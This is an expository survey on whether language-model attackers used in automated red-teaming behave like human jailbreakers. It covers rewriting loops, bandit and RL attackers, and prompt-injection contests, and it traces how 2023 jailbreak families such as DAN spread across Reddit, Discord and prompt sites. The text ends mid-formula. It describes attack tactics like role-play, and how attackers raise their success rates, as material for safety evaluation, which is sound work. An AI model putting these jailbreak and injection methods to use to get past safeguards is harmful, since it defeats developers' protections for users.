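# Simulated Attackers and Human Adaptation: Do Language Models Learn, Switch and Share Like Real Adversaries?

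## What it means to simulate a human attacker

A simulated attacker is a program that stands in for people who try to get around an AI system's safeguards. It usually runs on a large language model, the text-producing kind of AI behind chatbots. Companies train their chatbots and AI agents to refuse certain requests, and add filters, monitoring and account bans. To find gaps in these safeguards before real attackers do, companies hire people to attack their systems. They increasingly use other language models for the same work, which can write and revise thousands of attacks without a person.

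Some makers of these automated attackers also claim that their programs behave like human adversaries. Human attackers learn from refusals, change their approach, lose interest, and share tricks with one another. A program can be very good at breaking a chatbot's safeguards without doing any of these things the way people do.

### Attacks, and how testers count them

The target model is the AI system under attack, together with its safeguards. A jailbreak is an input meant to make that model give help its developer trained it to refuse. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classes it as an attack by the system's primary user, the person typing into the chat box. A prompt injection is an instruction that an outsider hides in a web page, email or document to divert an AI agent that reads it from its user's task. (NIST calls this "indirect" prompt injection and uses "prompt injection" more broadly.)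 *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by whose wishes the attacker defies, which are the model designer's in a jailbreak and the user's in a prompt injection.

Red-teaming means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. Automated red-teaming has three parts, which NIST lists as an attacker model, a target model and a judge. The attacker writes a prompt, the target responds, and the judge decides whether the response counts as a success. A trajectory is the sequence of one attacker's attempts and the target's responses. Most attempts use a recognisable tactic, such as role-play or obfuscation, and many different prompts can use the same tactic.

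Testers usually report an attack success rate, a term used for at least two different measures. *Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) divides the number of successful attacks by the number of attempts. The main measure in *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) is the share of harmful goals for which at least one attack succeeds. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published rates generally count goals rather than individual attacks, despite the name, and that researchers allow different numbers of tries per goal.

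An attacker's chance of success depends heavily on the number of attempts. If each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. When p is 1%, a single attempt nearly always fails, but 392 attempts (a figure that Chouldechova and colleagues take from one published attack) succeed about 98% of the time. The result also depends on how p varies across goals. Suppose one goal in ten has a success probability of 10% and the others have none. The average success rate for a single attempt is still 1%, but 392 attempts per goal now succeed only on that one goal in ten.

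The formula assumes an attacker who learns nothing and never gets discouraged. An attacker who learns from refusals raises p over successive attempts, and one who gets discouraged gives up sooner, which lowers K.

Judge errors also distort measured attack success rates. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge correctly labels 80% of the responses from each. The measured rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more successes on one system and raises more false alarms on the other.

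### Strength and fidelity

One reason to run an automated attacker is to find the worst that any attacker could do. Nasr and colleagues hold that a defence should face the strongest possible attacker, with no artificial limit on computing power, because they want to know whether the defence works, not how much effort it takes to break. The attacker does not need to resemble a person for this purpose, because a hole exists even if a machine finds it by a route no human would take. A failed search proves much less. On their account, it shows at best that the testers tried hard and did not break the defence.

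Another reason to simulate attackers is to forecast what real ones will do. For example, a developer may want to predict what people who relied on last week's jailbreak will do once it is patched, or how many banned users will come back under a new account. These forecasts need high fidelity, which means the simulated attacker's behaviour must closely match that of a stated human population.

Suppose a developer patches its chatbot to block a role-play jailbreak that 100 hobbyists had been using. Over the following week, 70 of them reword the old prompt a few times, 20 go to a forum for a new one, and 10 stop. Two of the 100 get through. Program A sends 50,000 queries overnight and gets through with a garbled string of characters that no hobbyist would think to type. Program B rewords, looks for new prompts and quits in the same proportions as the hobbyists, and gets through in two runs out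 of 100. Program A is the stronger attacker, but only Program B simulates the hobbyists faithfully. A developer who relied on B to certify the patch would miss a hole that a determined expert might find. A developer who used A to predict the week's traffic would watch for garbled strings when 70 people were rewording the role-play prompt. A matching success rate doesn't prove fidelity, because a third program might also get through in two runs out of 100 using only garbled strings.

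Researchers made this distinction well before chatbots. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) lists defence against a real adversary and measurement of the worst case as separate motives for testing. It argues that the motive should determine the method, so a spam filter, which has real opponents, needs a different evaluation from a self-driving car's vision system. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) gives the same two motives and remarks that one may want to know how a car copes with adversarial conditions without believing that anyone would try to crash it. Still, the two are easily conflated. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes red-teaming as both "mimicking the mindset and techniques of attackers" and preparing for worst cases, as if one exercise could do both.

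Computer security has a more clearly defined practice called adversary emulation, in which defenders re-enact the methods of known attackers from written intelligence reports. *Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation from MITRE ATT&CK Based Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026) uses one score for how well the re-enactment follows the intelligence and another for how often its steps execute successfully.

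Work on language models seldom measures both how skilled a simulated attacker is and how closely it resembles a human one. *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* (2024) presents a program that can "simulate adversarial users' ability to reason and converse", which is a claim more about skill than habits. Deng and colleagues go further and give their attacker a persona, such as a political strategist or a yoga instructor, because they expect a person's background to shape how they attack. They score the personas by success rate and by the variety of the prompts, but don't compare the prompts with ones written by real people in those occupations.

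The most fully worked-out case for forecasting comes from Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. Their hypothetical developer wants to bound the risk, one month ahead, that novices will use an AI assistant to cause large-scale harm. A red team records how long it takes to get harmful requests answered. Experts then estimate how long novices would persist. The risk is

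R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts at causing harm, D the damage per success, p(t) the chance of success after investing time t, and f(t) the distribution of the time people are willing to invest. Safeguards work by delay. Say a novice with an unguarded assistant would need ten days to reach a certain chance of success, and evading the safeguards adds fifteen. That chance now arrives on day 25, and a novice who quits on day 20 never gets there.

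The inputs to this calculation need different kinds of evidence. To estimate the time spent on evasion, Clymer and colleagues want red-teamers who are more competent than the average novice, rather than similar to one, so that the estimate errs on the safe side. Google DeepMind follows similar logic in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025): a real bad actor might put in much more effort than the testers, so the testers get compensating advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards. But f(t) describes when people give up, which can't be learned from skilled attacks. A developer can assume that everyone is very stubborn, but Clymer and colleagues warn that too much caution of this kind risks "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily. A faithful simulation of attackers would be useful here.

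### Three time scales of adaptation

Within a session, an attacker who is refused may reword the same request or try a different tactic. A change of tactic between two consecutive attempts is called a strategy switch.

In security research, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how it works. Such an attack could be a single prompt, sent once, so it need not be adaptive in the ordinary sense. The adaptive adversaries in *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* are closer to that sense, since they iterate against the model's own refusals. Nasr and colleagues describe both human and automated attackers as repeating the same loop, in which they propose an attack, score it, select the best candidates and update. People and programs may still differ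 in how they update.

Across sessions, the attacker may or may not come back the next day, and the target may have changed in the meantime. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, then warns the user, then bans the account. It also retrains its models against newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours. An attacker who encounters these defenses may open another account, switch tactics, move to a different company's model or give up. Giving up is easy to get wrong in a simulation because a program ordinarily stops when its budget runs out, while a person stops when bored, worried or satisfied.

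Testing can also fail to reproduce this time scale. A real misuser who finds a jailbreak that works on everything needs only a few answers a day, and the next patch may disable the jailbreak. A red-teamer with a stack of test requests could submit them all in one sitting. Clymer and colleagues therefore apply the patch after 24 hours or after a set number of answered requests, whichever comes first.

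Human attackers share techniques. When someone posts a jailbreak, others may copy it or modify it for their own purposes. Some people keep the jailbreaks they find private because publicity invites a patch. Clymer and colleagues note that those who find and share jailbreaks may have no harmful aim themselves but can still raise the risk from novices who do. Sharing can let a newcomer start with a technique that took someone else a hundred attempts to find, and the newcomer's trajectory alone will not show where it came from.

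### A formal frame

An attacker's history h is every attempt so far and the response to each, h = (a₁, r₁, a₂, r₂, …). An attacker with goal g is a rule π(a | h, g) that assigns a probability to each possible next action a. Actions include sending a prompt, waiting a day, opening a new account, posting a technique and quitting. An attacker who ignores refusals is the special case in which π does not depend on h. The probability of a strategy switch is the total probability that π assigns to attempts that use a different tactic from the last attempt.

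The target also has a rule, q(r | h, a), for the response r that it returns. The probability of a trajectory is the product of π(a | h, g) and q(r | h, a) over all its steps. A patch changes q but does not directly change π, although people then react to the new refusals. The attack distribution, meaning how often each tactic occurred last month, depends on both π and the old q, so a forecaster who knows only that distribution cannot tell what will happen under the new q. To forecast what happens after a patch, a simulator has to reproduce π accurately, including after histories that were rare before the patch.

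A population is a mixture of such rules. If a share w₁ of attackers follows rule π₁, a share w₂ follows π₂, and so on, the population's probability for a trajectory is the weighted average of its probabilities under each rule. A single rule that averages the attackers' choices at each step gives the wrong probabilities. For example, if half of all attackers always reword after a refusal and half always switch tactics, a program that chooses between the two by coin toss after each refusal has the correct average switching rate. But after five refusals, about 94% of the program's trajectories contain both rewording and switching, while none of the real attackers' trajectories do.

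Research on user simulators, language models that play the human side of a conversation, already has a similar framework. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) uses P for the distribution of real users' behaviour and Q for the distribution of simulated behaviour, where each simulated message depends on the user's goal and the conversation so far. A simulator has low precision if it shows behaviour that real users rarely show, and low recall if it misses behaviour that real users do show. Program A's garbled strings are a failure of precision. A program that only ever reworded, and left out the 20 hobbyists who went to the forum, would fail on recall. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) also distinguishes reproducing one user's conversation from preserving the diversity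 of a whole population, since success at the first does not guarantee success at the second.

A simulation can perhaps treat ordinary chatbot users as independent of one another, but attackers share techniques, so it must also model the channels between them. Each attacker has a memory m of techniques that came from other people, and the rule becomes π(a | h, m, g). If the person who finds a technique chooses to release it, a forum, chat group or black market passes it into another attacker's memory with some probability. A hundred attackers who share a good forum may act more like one attacker with a hundred times the attempts than like a hundred separate attackers. Clymer and colleagues assume in their risk model that attempts are independent, and in their simulation of a leaked jailbreak that the leak changes neither the number nor the spacing of attempts. They acknowledge that some of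 the risk model's assumptions are false and say that a developer can compensate with cautious numbers. That may be enough for an upper bound, but not for predicting who will pick up the leaked jailbreak or how soon.

### Which humans?

At least five populations go under the name of human attackers, and they differ in ways that should show up in π.

| Population | What they are after | What failure or a ban costs them |
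|---|---|---|
| Casual users | An answer the model refused, on the way to something else | An account they use for other things |
| Hobbyists | The puzzle, and standing among fellow enthusiasts | Some time, perhaps a new account |
| Prize competitors | Money or a ranking, under published rules | The prize |
| Paid experts | A wage, sometimes with a bonus for results | Working hours, perhaps the next contract |
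| Criminals | The forbidden help itself, for fraud, theft or worse | Money, time, and possible exposure to the police |

The categories overlap, and one person can move between them. Problems arise when data on one category are used to support a claim about another. This happens easily because competitors and paid experts work under observation, while criminals try to avoid it. One red-teamer interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) described trying to "take the user's perspective", so even human testing can involve simulating someone else.

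Incentives also affect the recorded data. Clymer and colleagues would pay contractors a flat wage plus a bonus, pay bounty competitors only for requests fulfilled, and drop contractors who do much worse than the rest. These rules make sense for building a strong team, but they remove the people who get stuck, so the remaining trajectories would be a poor guide to how often novices give up. They also define a novice narrowly, as a lone individual with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend. That definition excludes fraud rings, although novices and fraud rings both belong in the bottom row of the table.

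Chouldechova and colleagues ask anyone who reports a success rate to state what counts as success, which goals the attacks pursue and under what conditions. A claim that a simulation is faithful also has to specify which people it simulates. Readers can check the claim that a simulation "reproduces how often hobbyists with free accounts change tactics in the week after a patch", but they can't check the claim that it "simulates adversarial users", because that doesn't specify which users.

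## How automated attackers learn from failure

The designers of an automated attacker decide how it responds when a target model refuses. Their main choices are what the system remembers, how it picks the next attempt, what a failure changes, and when it stops. In the attacker's rule π(a | h, g), memory is the part of the history h that can still affect the next action, and the stopping rule sets the probability of quitting.

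*Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) sorts automated red-teaming methods by what they keep for later use, which may be prompts, archives of attacks, strategies or whole attack programs. The table shows five common designs.

| Design | What it remembers | How it picks the next attempt | What a failure changes | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting loop | Prompts, responses and scores for the current goal | A language model reads them and writes a revision | Adds one more entry to that text | At success, or after a set number of attempts |
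| Tactic library | Tactics that worked on earlier goals | It looks up a stored tactic and adapts it | Often nothing lasting | When the goals or attempts run out |
| Bandit | An estimated success rate for each tactic | It favours high estimates but still tries uncertain ones | Lowers an estimate | After a set number of trials |
| Population | An archive of varied attacks | It varies existing attacks and keeps the better ones | Removes the failed variant | After a set number of rounds |
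| Weight updates | Changes to the attacker model itself | The changed model writes new attacks | Makes similar attacks less likely | After a set number of rounds |

Real systems often mix these designs. For instance, a program may run a rewriting loop on each goal and store whatever worked in a library.

### Loops, libraries and populations

In a rewriting loop, the attacker model reads its earlier prompts, the target's responses and the judge's scores, then writes a new prompt. One variant explores several revisions at once, as branches of a tree, and drops the weak ones. The attacker model never changes. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Red-TTT* that the loop can therefore gain from feedback only what an unchanged model can infer from a growing text, and that it discards this text when work on the goal ends. In their tests, two well-known loops of this kind succeeded on fewer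 goals than a program that sampled the same number of attempts without using the results.

A library lets an attacker carry lessons from one goal to the next. *RedCodeAgent* (2025) describes an attacker that starts with an empty memory, works through its test cases in order and stores its experience after each success. Its memory at the tenth case therefore depends on which nine came before. It doesn't store failures, so it has no lasting record of which tactics don't work. Successes can also be poor lessons. *Agent Hacks Agents* criticises existing systems for recording what worked but not the conditions that made it work.

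Population methods borrow from evolution. A language model writes variants of a set of starting prompts, and the program keeps the promising ones as parents for the next round. Some versions sort the attacks by type of harm and style of attack so that one successful kind doesn't crowd out the rest. Deng and colleagues ran such a program for 200 rounds of ten variants each, because success rates in earlier work had usually levelled off by then.

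The output of such a program is hard to compare with a human trajectory. Two consecutive attempts may descend from unrelated parents, so a change of tactic between them may not be a reaction to the last refusal. Counting strategy switches in the log would partly measure how the program schedules its work.

### A bandit with two tactics

A bandit algorithm, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, chooses repeatedly among tactics with unknown odds of success. It has to balance using the tactic that has worked best so far against trying others that might work better.

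Suppose an attacker has two tactics, A and B. Tactic A has worked on both of its two tries, and nobody has tried B. If the algorithm starts by treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then after s successes in n tries the expected success rate of a tactic is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

That gives A an expected success rate of 3/4 and B one of 1/2. In a common version of the algorithm, called Thompson sampling, the attacker draws one plausible success rate at random for each tactic and uses the tactic with the higher draw. B's draws are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the chance that A's draw is higher equals A's expected rate, and the attacker chooses A 75% of the time rather than every time.

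Now suppose A fails. Its expected success rate drops to 3/5, and the chance that the algorithm switches to B rises from 25% to 40%. If it does switch and B fails too, B's expected success rate drops to 1/3, and the chance that the algorithm goes back to A rises to 80%.

| Results so far | Expected rate of A | Expected rate of B | Chance that A is next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worked 2 times out of 2, B untried | 0.75 | 0.50 | 75% |
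| A worked 2 times out of 3, B untried | 0.60 | 0.50 | 60% |
| A worked 2 times out of 3, B failed once | 0.60 | 0.33 | 80% |

This simple version uses only the counts, so a failure from last month weighs as much as one from a minute ago, and a flat refusal weighs as much as a response that almost complied. The models of human adversaries that researchers have fitted to repeated security games can help test whether people weigh their failures this way.

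Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, built a much larger bandit at the bank Capital One. It draws on a public collection of about 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 tactics, which other researchers had gathered from the internet. Each attack combines one request with two tactics. This allows more than 8 trillion combinations, too many to keep a separate count for each, so a small neural network predicts success from the meaning of the texts. One failure can therefore also lower the score of similar combinations that the system has never tried. In each of 10,000 trials, the system samples 500 random combinations, draws a plausible success rate for each and passes the combination with the highest rate to a language model, which writes the attack.

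Random combinations succeeded in 8.8% of trials against Llama-3-70B, an older open model. The bandit succeeded in 15.5% when Zymet and colleagues set it to explore widely, and in 45.0% when they set it to concentrate on what had worked. The second setting also raised success on two other older models, from 25.2% to 56.7% on one and from 18.3% to 55.8% on the other.

After a success, this system blocks the winning combination from further use, which forces it to look for others. The rule makes sense for a safety team that wants examples of many different weaknesses. It has no obvious human counterpart, since a hobbyist who had just found a working jailbreak would presumably use it again.

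### Attackers that retrain themselves

An attacker can also learn by changing its own weights, the numerical parameters that a model acquires in training. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacker to write 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests. A judge gave each attack a mark r of 1 for success or 0 for failure, and the training procedure compared each mark with the rest of its batch:

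Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

Here r̄ is the average mark in the batch and σ is the standard deviation. Attacks with a positive Aᵢ become more likely, and attacks with a negative one become less likely. If 4 of the 16 attacks succeed, each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If 12 succeed, each failure scores about −1.7, so the same failure counts three times as much. If all 16 fail, every score is zero and the attacker learns nothing from the batch, whereas a person would probably draw some conclusion from 16 refusals in a row by a chatbot.

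Hu and colleagues deal with this problem by giving partial credit, so that an attacker can learn from a round in which nothing fully succeeds. Their system returns to its original weights before every new goal, so what it learns about one goal doesn't carry over to the next.

Rewarding success alone tends to make an attacker repetitive. Tava measured how widely an attacker's attempts at the same request varied in meaning. After 12 rounds of training against a target that never changed, the spread was 49.6% of what it had been before training. When the target also learned to refuse the attacks that had worked, the spread was 89.1%, so updating the target slowed the narrowing but didn't prevent it. Attacks that resembled earlier successes were 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed than attacks that resembled earlier failures, so the reward favored staying close to what had worked.

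Tava ran each condition only once, so the exact figures may not hold up. But the trend matters for anyone using such an attacker as a stand-in for a population, because the longer it trains, the less its attack distribution reflects anything except what the judge rewards.

### What further rounds add

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of how much repeated attempts help an attacker. The researchers wrote 21 scenarios in which an AI model does an office job, such as sorting support tickets, while an attacker controls part of what it reads. The attacker wins if the model's output breaks a fixed rule, for example by including a code the model must not reveal. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and target, in every pairing, over 945 contests.

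Each contest lasted up to 15 rounds and ended at the first success. The target had no memory of earlier attempts, while the attacker kept a record of all its attempts, the target's responses and the feedback from the scoring check.

In the first round, attackers succeeded in 0.0% of contests against Opus, 0.0% against GPT-5.4 and 1.0% against Gemini. After 15 rounds, they had succeeded in 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, respectively. Testing only one attempt would have shown no successful attacks against Opus or GPT-5.4.

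| Rounds allowed | Contests won by the attacker, out of 945 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 35 | 3.7% |
| 5 | 48 | 5.1% |
| 10 | 85 | 9.0% |
| 15 | 108 | 11.4% |

The total was still rising when the contests ended, but more slowly. Attackers won about 1.7% of the contests they hadn't yet won per round in rounds 2 and 3, and about 0.5% per round in rounds 11 to 15. They may have learned quickly and then run out of ideas. Or the easy contests may have ended early and left the hard ones, which would produce the same decline even if every attacker kept improving. Difficulty clearly varied, since six of the 21 scenarios produced no successes.

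An attacker with 15 attempts would win more often than one with a single attempt even if it learned nothing, so Jain and colleagues ran a smaller experiment to separate the effect of learning from that of extra attempts. On three scenarios, attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the responses won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers that had 15 attempts but no record of them won none of 36. The comparison is small. Opus accounted for 11 of the 13 wins and GPT-5.4 for only 2, although each model played half of the contests. How much an automated attacker learns from a record of its failures seems to depend heavily on the model.

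Hu and colleagues ran a larger test of whether an attacker gains from learning or only from making more attempts. An attacker that updated its weights during the attack succeeded on 72.4% of goals on average, compared with 55.9% for the same attacker when it made the same number of attempts without updating.

Targets defend better when they remember earlier attempts. In another experiment by Jain and colleagues, an attacker won 31 of 54 contests against targets with no memory of earlier rounds, but 17 of 54 against targets that remembered them. A person attacking a chatbot can either keep arguing in one chat, where the target remembers earlier attempts, or open a new chat for each try, where it doesn't. A simulation that always starts afresh leaves out this choice.

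### Instructions and personas

An automated attacker's results also depend on parts of the set-up unrelated to the target. Jain and colleagues ran a competition in which every entrant used the same language model and wrote only the program around it. Success rates still differed by 23 percentage points across the programs.

The wording of the instructions matters too. Psychologists use the term "framing effect" for a change in people's responses caused by how a problem is presented. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested for a similar effect in an automated attacker. They took five sets of instructions that organisations including Anthropic and Meta had used with human red-teamers. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. The attacker produced 100 attacks under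 each version, refined them in a rewriting loop and sent them to five target models. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results.

Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they didn't. They succeeded less often when the instructions explicitly defined harm (15.1%) than when they didn't (18.7%). Short and long instructions had higher success rates (18.0% and 19.2%) than medium-length ones (14.9%). The success rate was 18.3% when the instructions named a broad category of harm, 16.1% when they named a narrower category, and 17.3% when they named one specific harm.

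The evidence is stronger for some of these effects than for others. Feffer and colleagues deliberately varied the kind of harm and the level of detail, but the examples and definitions came with particular sets of instructions. There were only five sets, so something else about them could explain the apparent effect of examples and definitions. The main patterns appeared again when the team repeated the work with a stronger model, first as attacker and then as target.

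No people took part in the experiment, so the study measures how sensitive the simulator is to its instructions. Feffer and colleagues say that simulations are no substitute for research with human participants. A human red-teamer might gain more from examples than the program did, or ignore the wording of the instructions. A simulator could match a human success rate under one set of instructions and miss it by several points under another that a person would read as the same task. A developer who tunes a simulator to human data therefore needs to check that the match holds when the instructions are reworded.

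Personas are a more deliberate way to shift the output. Deng and colleagues add personas to the population method, and a language model rewrites each prompt as the persona might. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) extended the tests from one target model to six and scored diversity by how few words the prompts shared. Without personas, the original program averaged 0.592 for diversity and had a success rate of 15.3%. When the program invented a suitable ordinary user for each prompt, diversity rose 13%, to 0.670, but the success rate barely moved, to 16.0%. Invented experts raised the success rate to 22.3% and diversity to 0.632.

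Fixed expert personas involved a trade-off between success and variety. A "historical revisionist" gave the highest success rate, 25.7%, but its prompts were slightly less varied than those written without a persona, because they all carried traces of the same character. The two fixed ordinary-user personas, a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor, had slightly lower success rates than the original program.

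A score based on shared words can't distinguish a new tactic from an old one reworded. According to the 2025 paper, the method is "not designed to realistically emulate" what human red-teamers with the personas' backgrounds would do, and according to the 2026 paper, the personas can be stereotypical. One of the 11 practitioners who tried the newer tool said most of its prompts sounded like an outsider describing a group. A developer could reasonably use personas to widen a search, but neither paper supports using them to predict how a given group of people attacks.

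### How the designs differ from people

Attempts take an automated attacker little time. Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* reports that 10,000 trials of the Capital One bandit took between 70 and 120 hours of processor time, or 25 to 43 seconds per trial. A person typing one prompt a minute without sleeping would need about a week. Someone with only an evening can't learn from thousands of failures, so even if the person and the bandit came to favour the same tactic, they would have learned it differently.

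Automated attackers have a complete record of an attack while it lasts. In the experiments of Jain and colleagues, the attackers had access to every earlier prompt and response, word for word. Once work on a goal ends, a simple prompt-rewriting loop keeps none of this record, and the attacker of Hu and colleagues returns to its starting weights. A person is likely to forget some details but keep a general sense of what works, and apply it to the next request or to another company's model.

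These programs don't get tired or discouraged, so they provide no information about f(t), the distribution of how much time people are willing to spend. A designer could add a probability of quitting after each refusal, but they would need human data to set it. Feffer and colleagues list incentives, from prize money to appeals to help make AI safer, as one way that real red-teaming instructions differ, and mark them "not applicable" in their own simulations.

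The programs also face no risk of a ban. In Jain and colleagues' contests, no account is at stake, and the fifteenth attempt reaches the target under the same conditions as the first. A person who expects to be suspended after a few suspicious requests may choose milder prompts, space them out or save the best one. An attacker trained without that penalty has no opportunity to learn such caution.

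Most automated attackers run on models that have safety training of their own, which restricts the attacks they try. Jain and colleagues note that their attackers could not explore strategies that the underlying models refuse. Feffer and colleagues had to switch off their attacker's step-by-step reasoning because it led to refusals. People hold back for other reasons. In the user study of the persona tool, one participant who wrote a persona in the first person said it "felt too close" and they kept pulling back. A simulator might therefore avoid the same topic as a person only by coincidence, and a small change to the attacker model could remove the resemblance.

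Simulated attackers perhaps differ most from human ones in how they share techniques. A tactic library carries a technique from one problem to the next, as a forum does, but it records every success immediately and in full, and every later attempt can draw on it. Human attackers may keep a technique private, post a garbled version or miss someone else's post. The Capital One bandit starts with thousands of tactics that people had already put online, so it uses what people have shared without modelling how tactics spread.

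Jain and colleagues studied something closer to a group of attackers. The pooled results of their three attacker models contained 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best single model found, from three times as many contests. But the models never saw one another's work. The count also treats any two inputs with different wording as distinct, and the pooled totals exactly equal the sum of the three separate totals, so the count can't distinguish different tactics from the same tactics in different words.

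In their replay experiment, they resent 62 winning sequences of inputs without changes. The sequences worked in 67% of trials against the model they had originally beaten, but in only 12% against the other two. A newcomer who copied a technique word for word would therefore do well against the same model but badly against others. Adapting the technique might help, but the experiment did not test this.

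Other systems do use several cooperating agents. Those that Feffer and colleagues mention divide attacking and optimising between agents, so the agents resemble a project team more than strangers on a forum.

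## What the records of jailbreak communities show

Forums and prompt-sharing sites are the main public evidence on how jailbreak techniques pass from one attacker to another, because their dated posts show which prompts people shared, where, and for how long. The fullest record covers 2023, when a single pasted prompt often jailbroke ChatGPT. The failure rates of that year's models are long out of date, but attackers' habits may have changed less.

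### A year of shared prompts

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. They classed 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks, mostly based on users' labels. Three people then checked a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks.

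Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 632 (78.7%) shared only one. Another 28 accounts stayed active for more than 100 days and shared nine each on average. The busiest posted 36 on three Discord servers over 250 days, and quickly moved on from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard. These 28 accounts, 3.5% of the total, supplied about 18% of the jailbreaks if their prompts don't overlap. Shen and colleagues conclude that most sharers are amateurs. That seems likely, although someone who posts once may have made hundreds of attempts in private, and one person can hold several accounts.

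To trace copying, Shen and colleagues counted the single-character edits separating each pair of jailbreaks. They linked the pairs that were similar enough and used a clustering algorithm to sort the linked prompts into 131 families, which they call "communities". Prompts in a family share wording, but not necessarily a tactic. Someone who rewrote an old role-play trick from scratch would start a new family, so the number of families is a poor measure of how many tactics people used or how often they switched.

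About 91% of the families had fewer than nine prompts. A small family typically involved two accounts, reached two sources and lasted 42 days. The 11 larger families averaged 24 accounts, seven sources and 208 days. The earliest of these grew out of a role-play prompt called DAN ("Do Anything Now"). It appeared on a Reddit forum on January 8, 2023, reached other forums and Discord about a month later, and stopped spreading after October, possibly because OpenAI kept patching ChatGPT against it.

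Shen and colleagues suggest that a jailbreak prompt spreads once people find that it works and otherwise soon vanishes, but their own tests support this only weakly. When they attached jailbreaks to forbidden questions and put them to the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, prompts from the 11 large families succeeded in 68.5% of attempts, and 129 prompts sampled from the other families succeeded in 64.4%. Sixteen of those 129 worked in more than 95% of attempts but never became popular. An early post on a busy forum may matter as much to a prompt's spread as how well the prompt works. An automated attacker that stores every success in a library and reuses the best would not reproduce this pattern, because it would have kept those 16 prompts.

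People also seem to prefer tactics that are easy to write. In *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) sorted 78 jailbreaks from the website JailbreakChat by tactic and found that 76 relied on some kind of pretence. Role-play appeared in 70 of the 78 and succeeded in 87% of attempts. Two patterns that claimed special access succeeded in about 93% of attempts but appeared in only a dozen prompts. Liu and colleagues suggest that such tactics are rare because they require technical knowledge. A bandit algorithm that learned from success rates alone would have come to favour these two patterns.

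### How prompts travelled

Most large families began on Reddit or Discord. They reached the prompt-sharing websites 23 days later on average, but the delay varied widely. One family, which Shen and colleagues named "Anarchy", took 109 days to spread from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Its recorded activity lasted only 159 days, so it was absent from Reddit for almost all of that time.

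Some of this delay was deliberate. Shen and colleagues found Discord commenters asking others not to post the prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection. A simulation that shares every discovery with everyone at once would have given Reddit users the "Anarchy" prompts nearly five months too early.

The routes also changed within the year. Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord supplied between 62% and 100% of each month's jailbreaks. From September, websites supplied more than 75%, and several new families appeared on the website FlowGPT, including two found nowhere else. Shen and colleagues think that users had begun to package a jailbreak and a model as a ready-made service and to advertise it on forums. A model of how jailbreaks spread that fitted the spring of 2023 would have been wrong about the direction of spread by the autumn.

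Jailbreaks also grew longer. They averaged 555 tokens (words or pieces of words), 1.5 times the average for ordinary shared prompts, and their length peaked in June, September and November 2023. OpenAI released updated models in the same three months, and Shen and colleagues see a connection, but three coinciding months are weak evidence that attackers were adapting to the updates. The later peaks may instead reflect the move to FlowGPT, where many jailbreaks were long erotic or violent stories. Even if people were adding length in response to refusals, it isn't clear that this helped them, since the correlation between a prompt's length and its success rate was weak (0.156) and not statistically significant.

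### A model of who copies what

A post shows that someone shared a prompt, not that anyone used it. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) needed data on use to study how quickly a jailbreak detector goes out of date. Companies keep their chatbot logs private, so the researchers constructed a day-by-day stream of the jailbreaks a chatbot might have received in 2023.

Piet and colleagues began with JailbreakChat, where visitors voted prompts up or down. They used 188 Internet Archive snapshots of the site, saved between February and December 2023, to recover the net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) of 76 general-purpose jailbreaks. They estimated the totals for the days between snapshots by linear interpolation, and treated the day a prompt's votes peaked as the day it first appeared.

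A small model of attackers then turned votes into use. It has two types of user. Novices want something that works and tend to come across well-known prompts, so they choose prompt i with a probability proportional to its net votes, vᵢ. Experienced users follow whatever is trending, so they choose in proportion to the rate at which its votes are growing, dvᵢ/dt. In both cases,

P(i) = φᵢ / (φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₘ)

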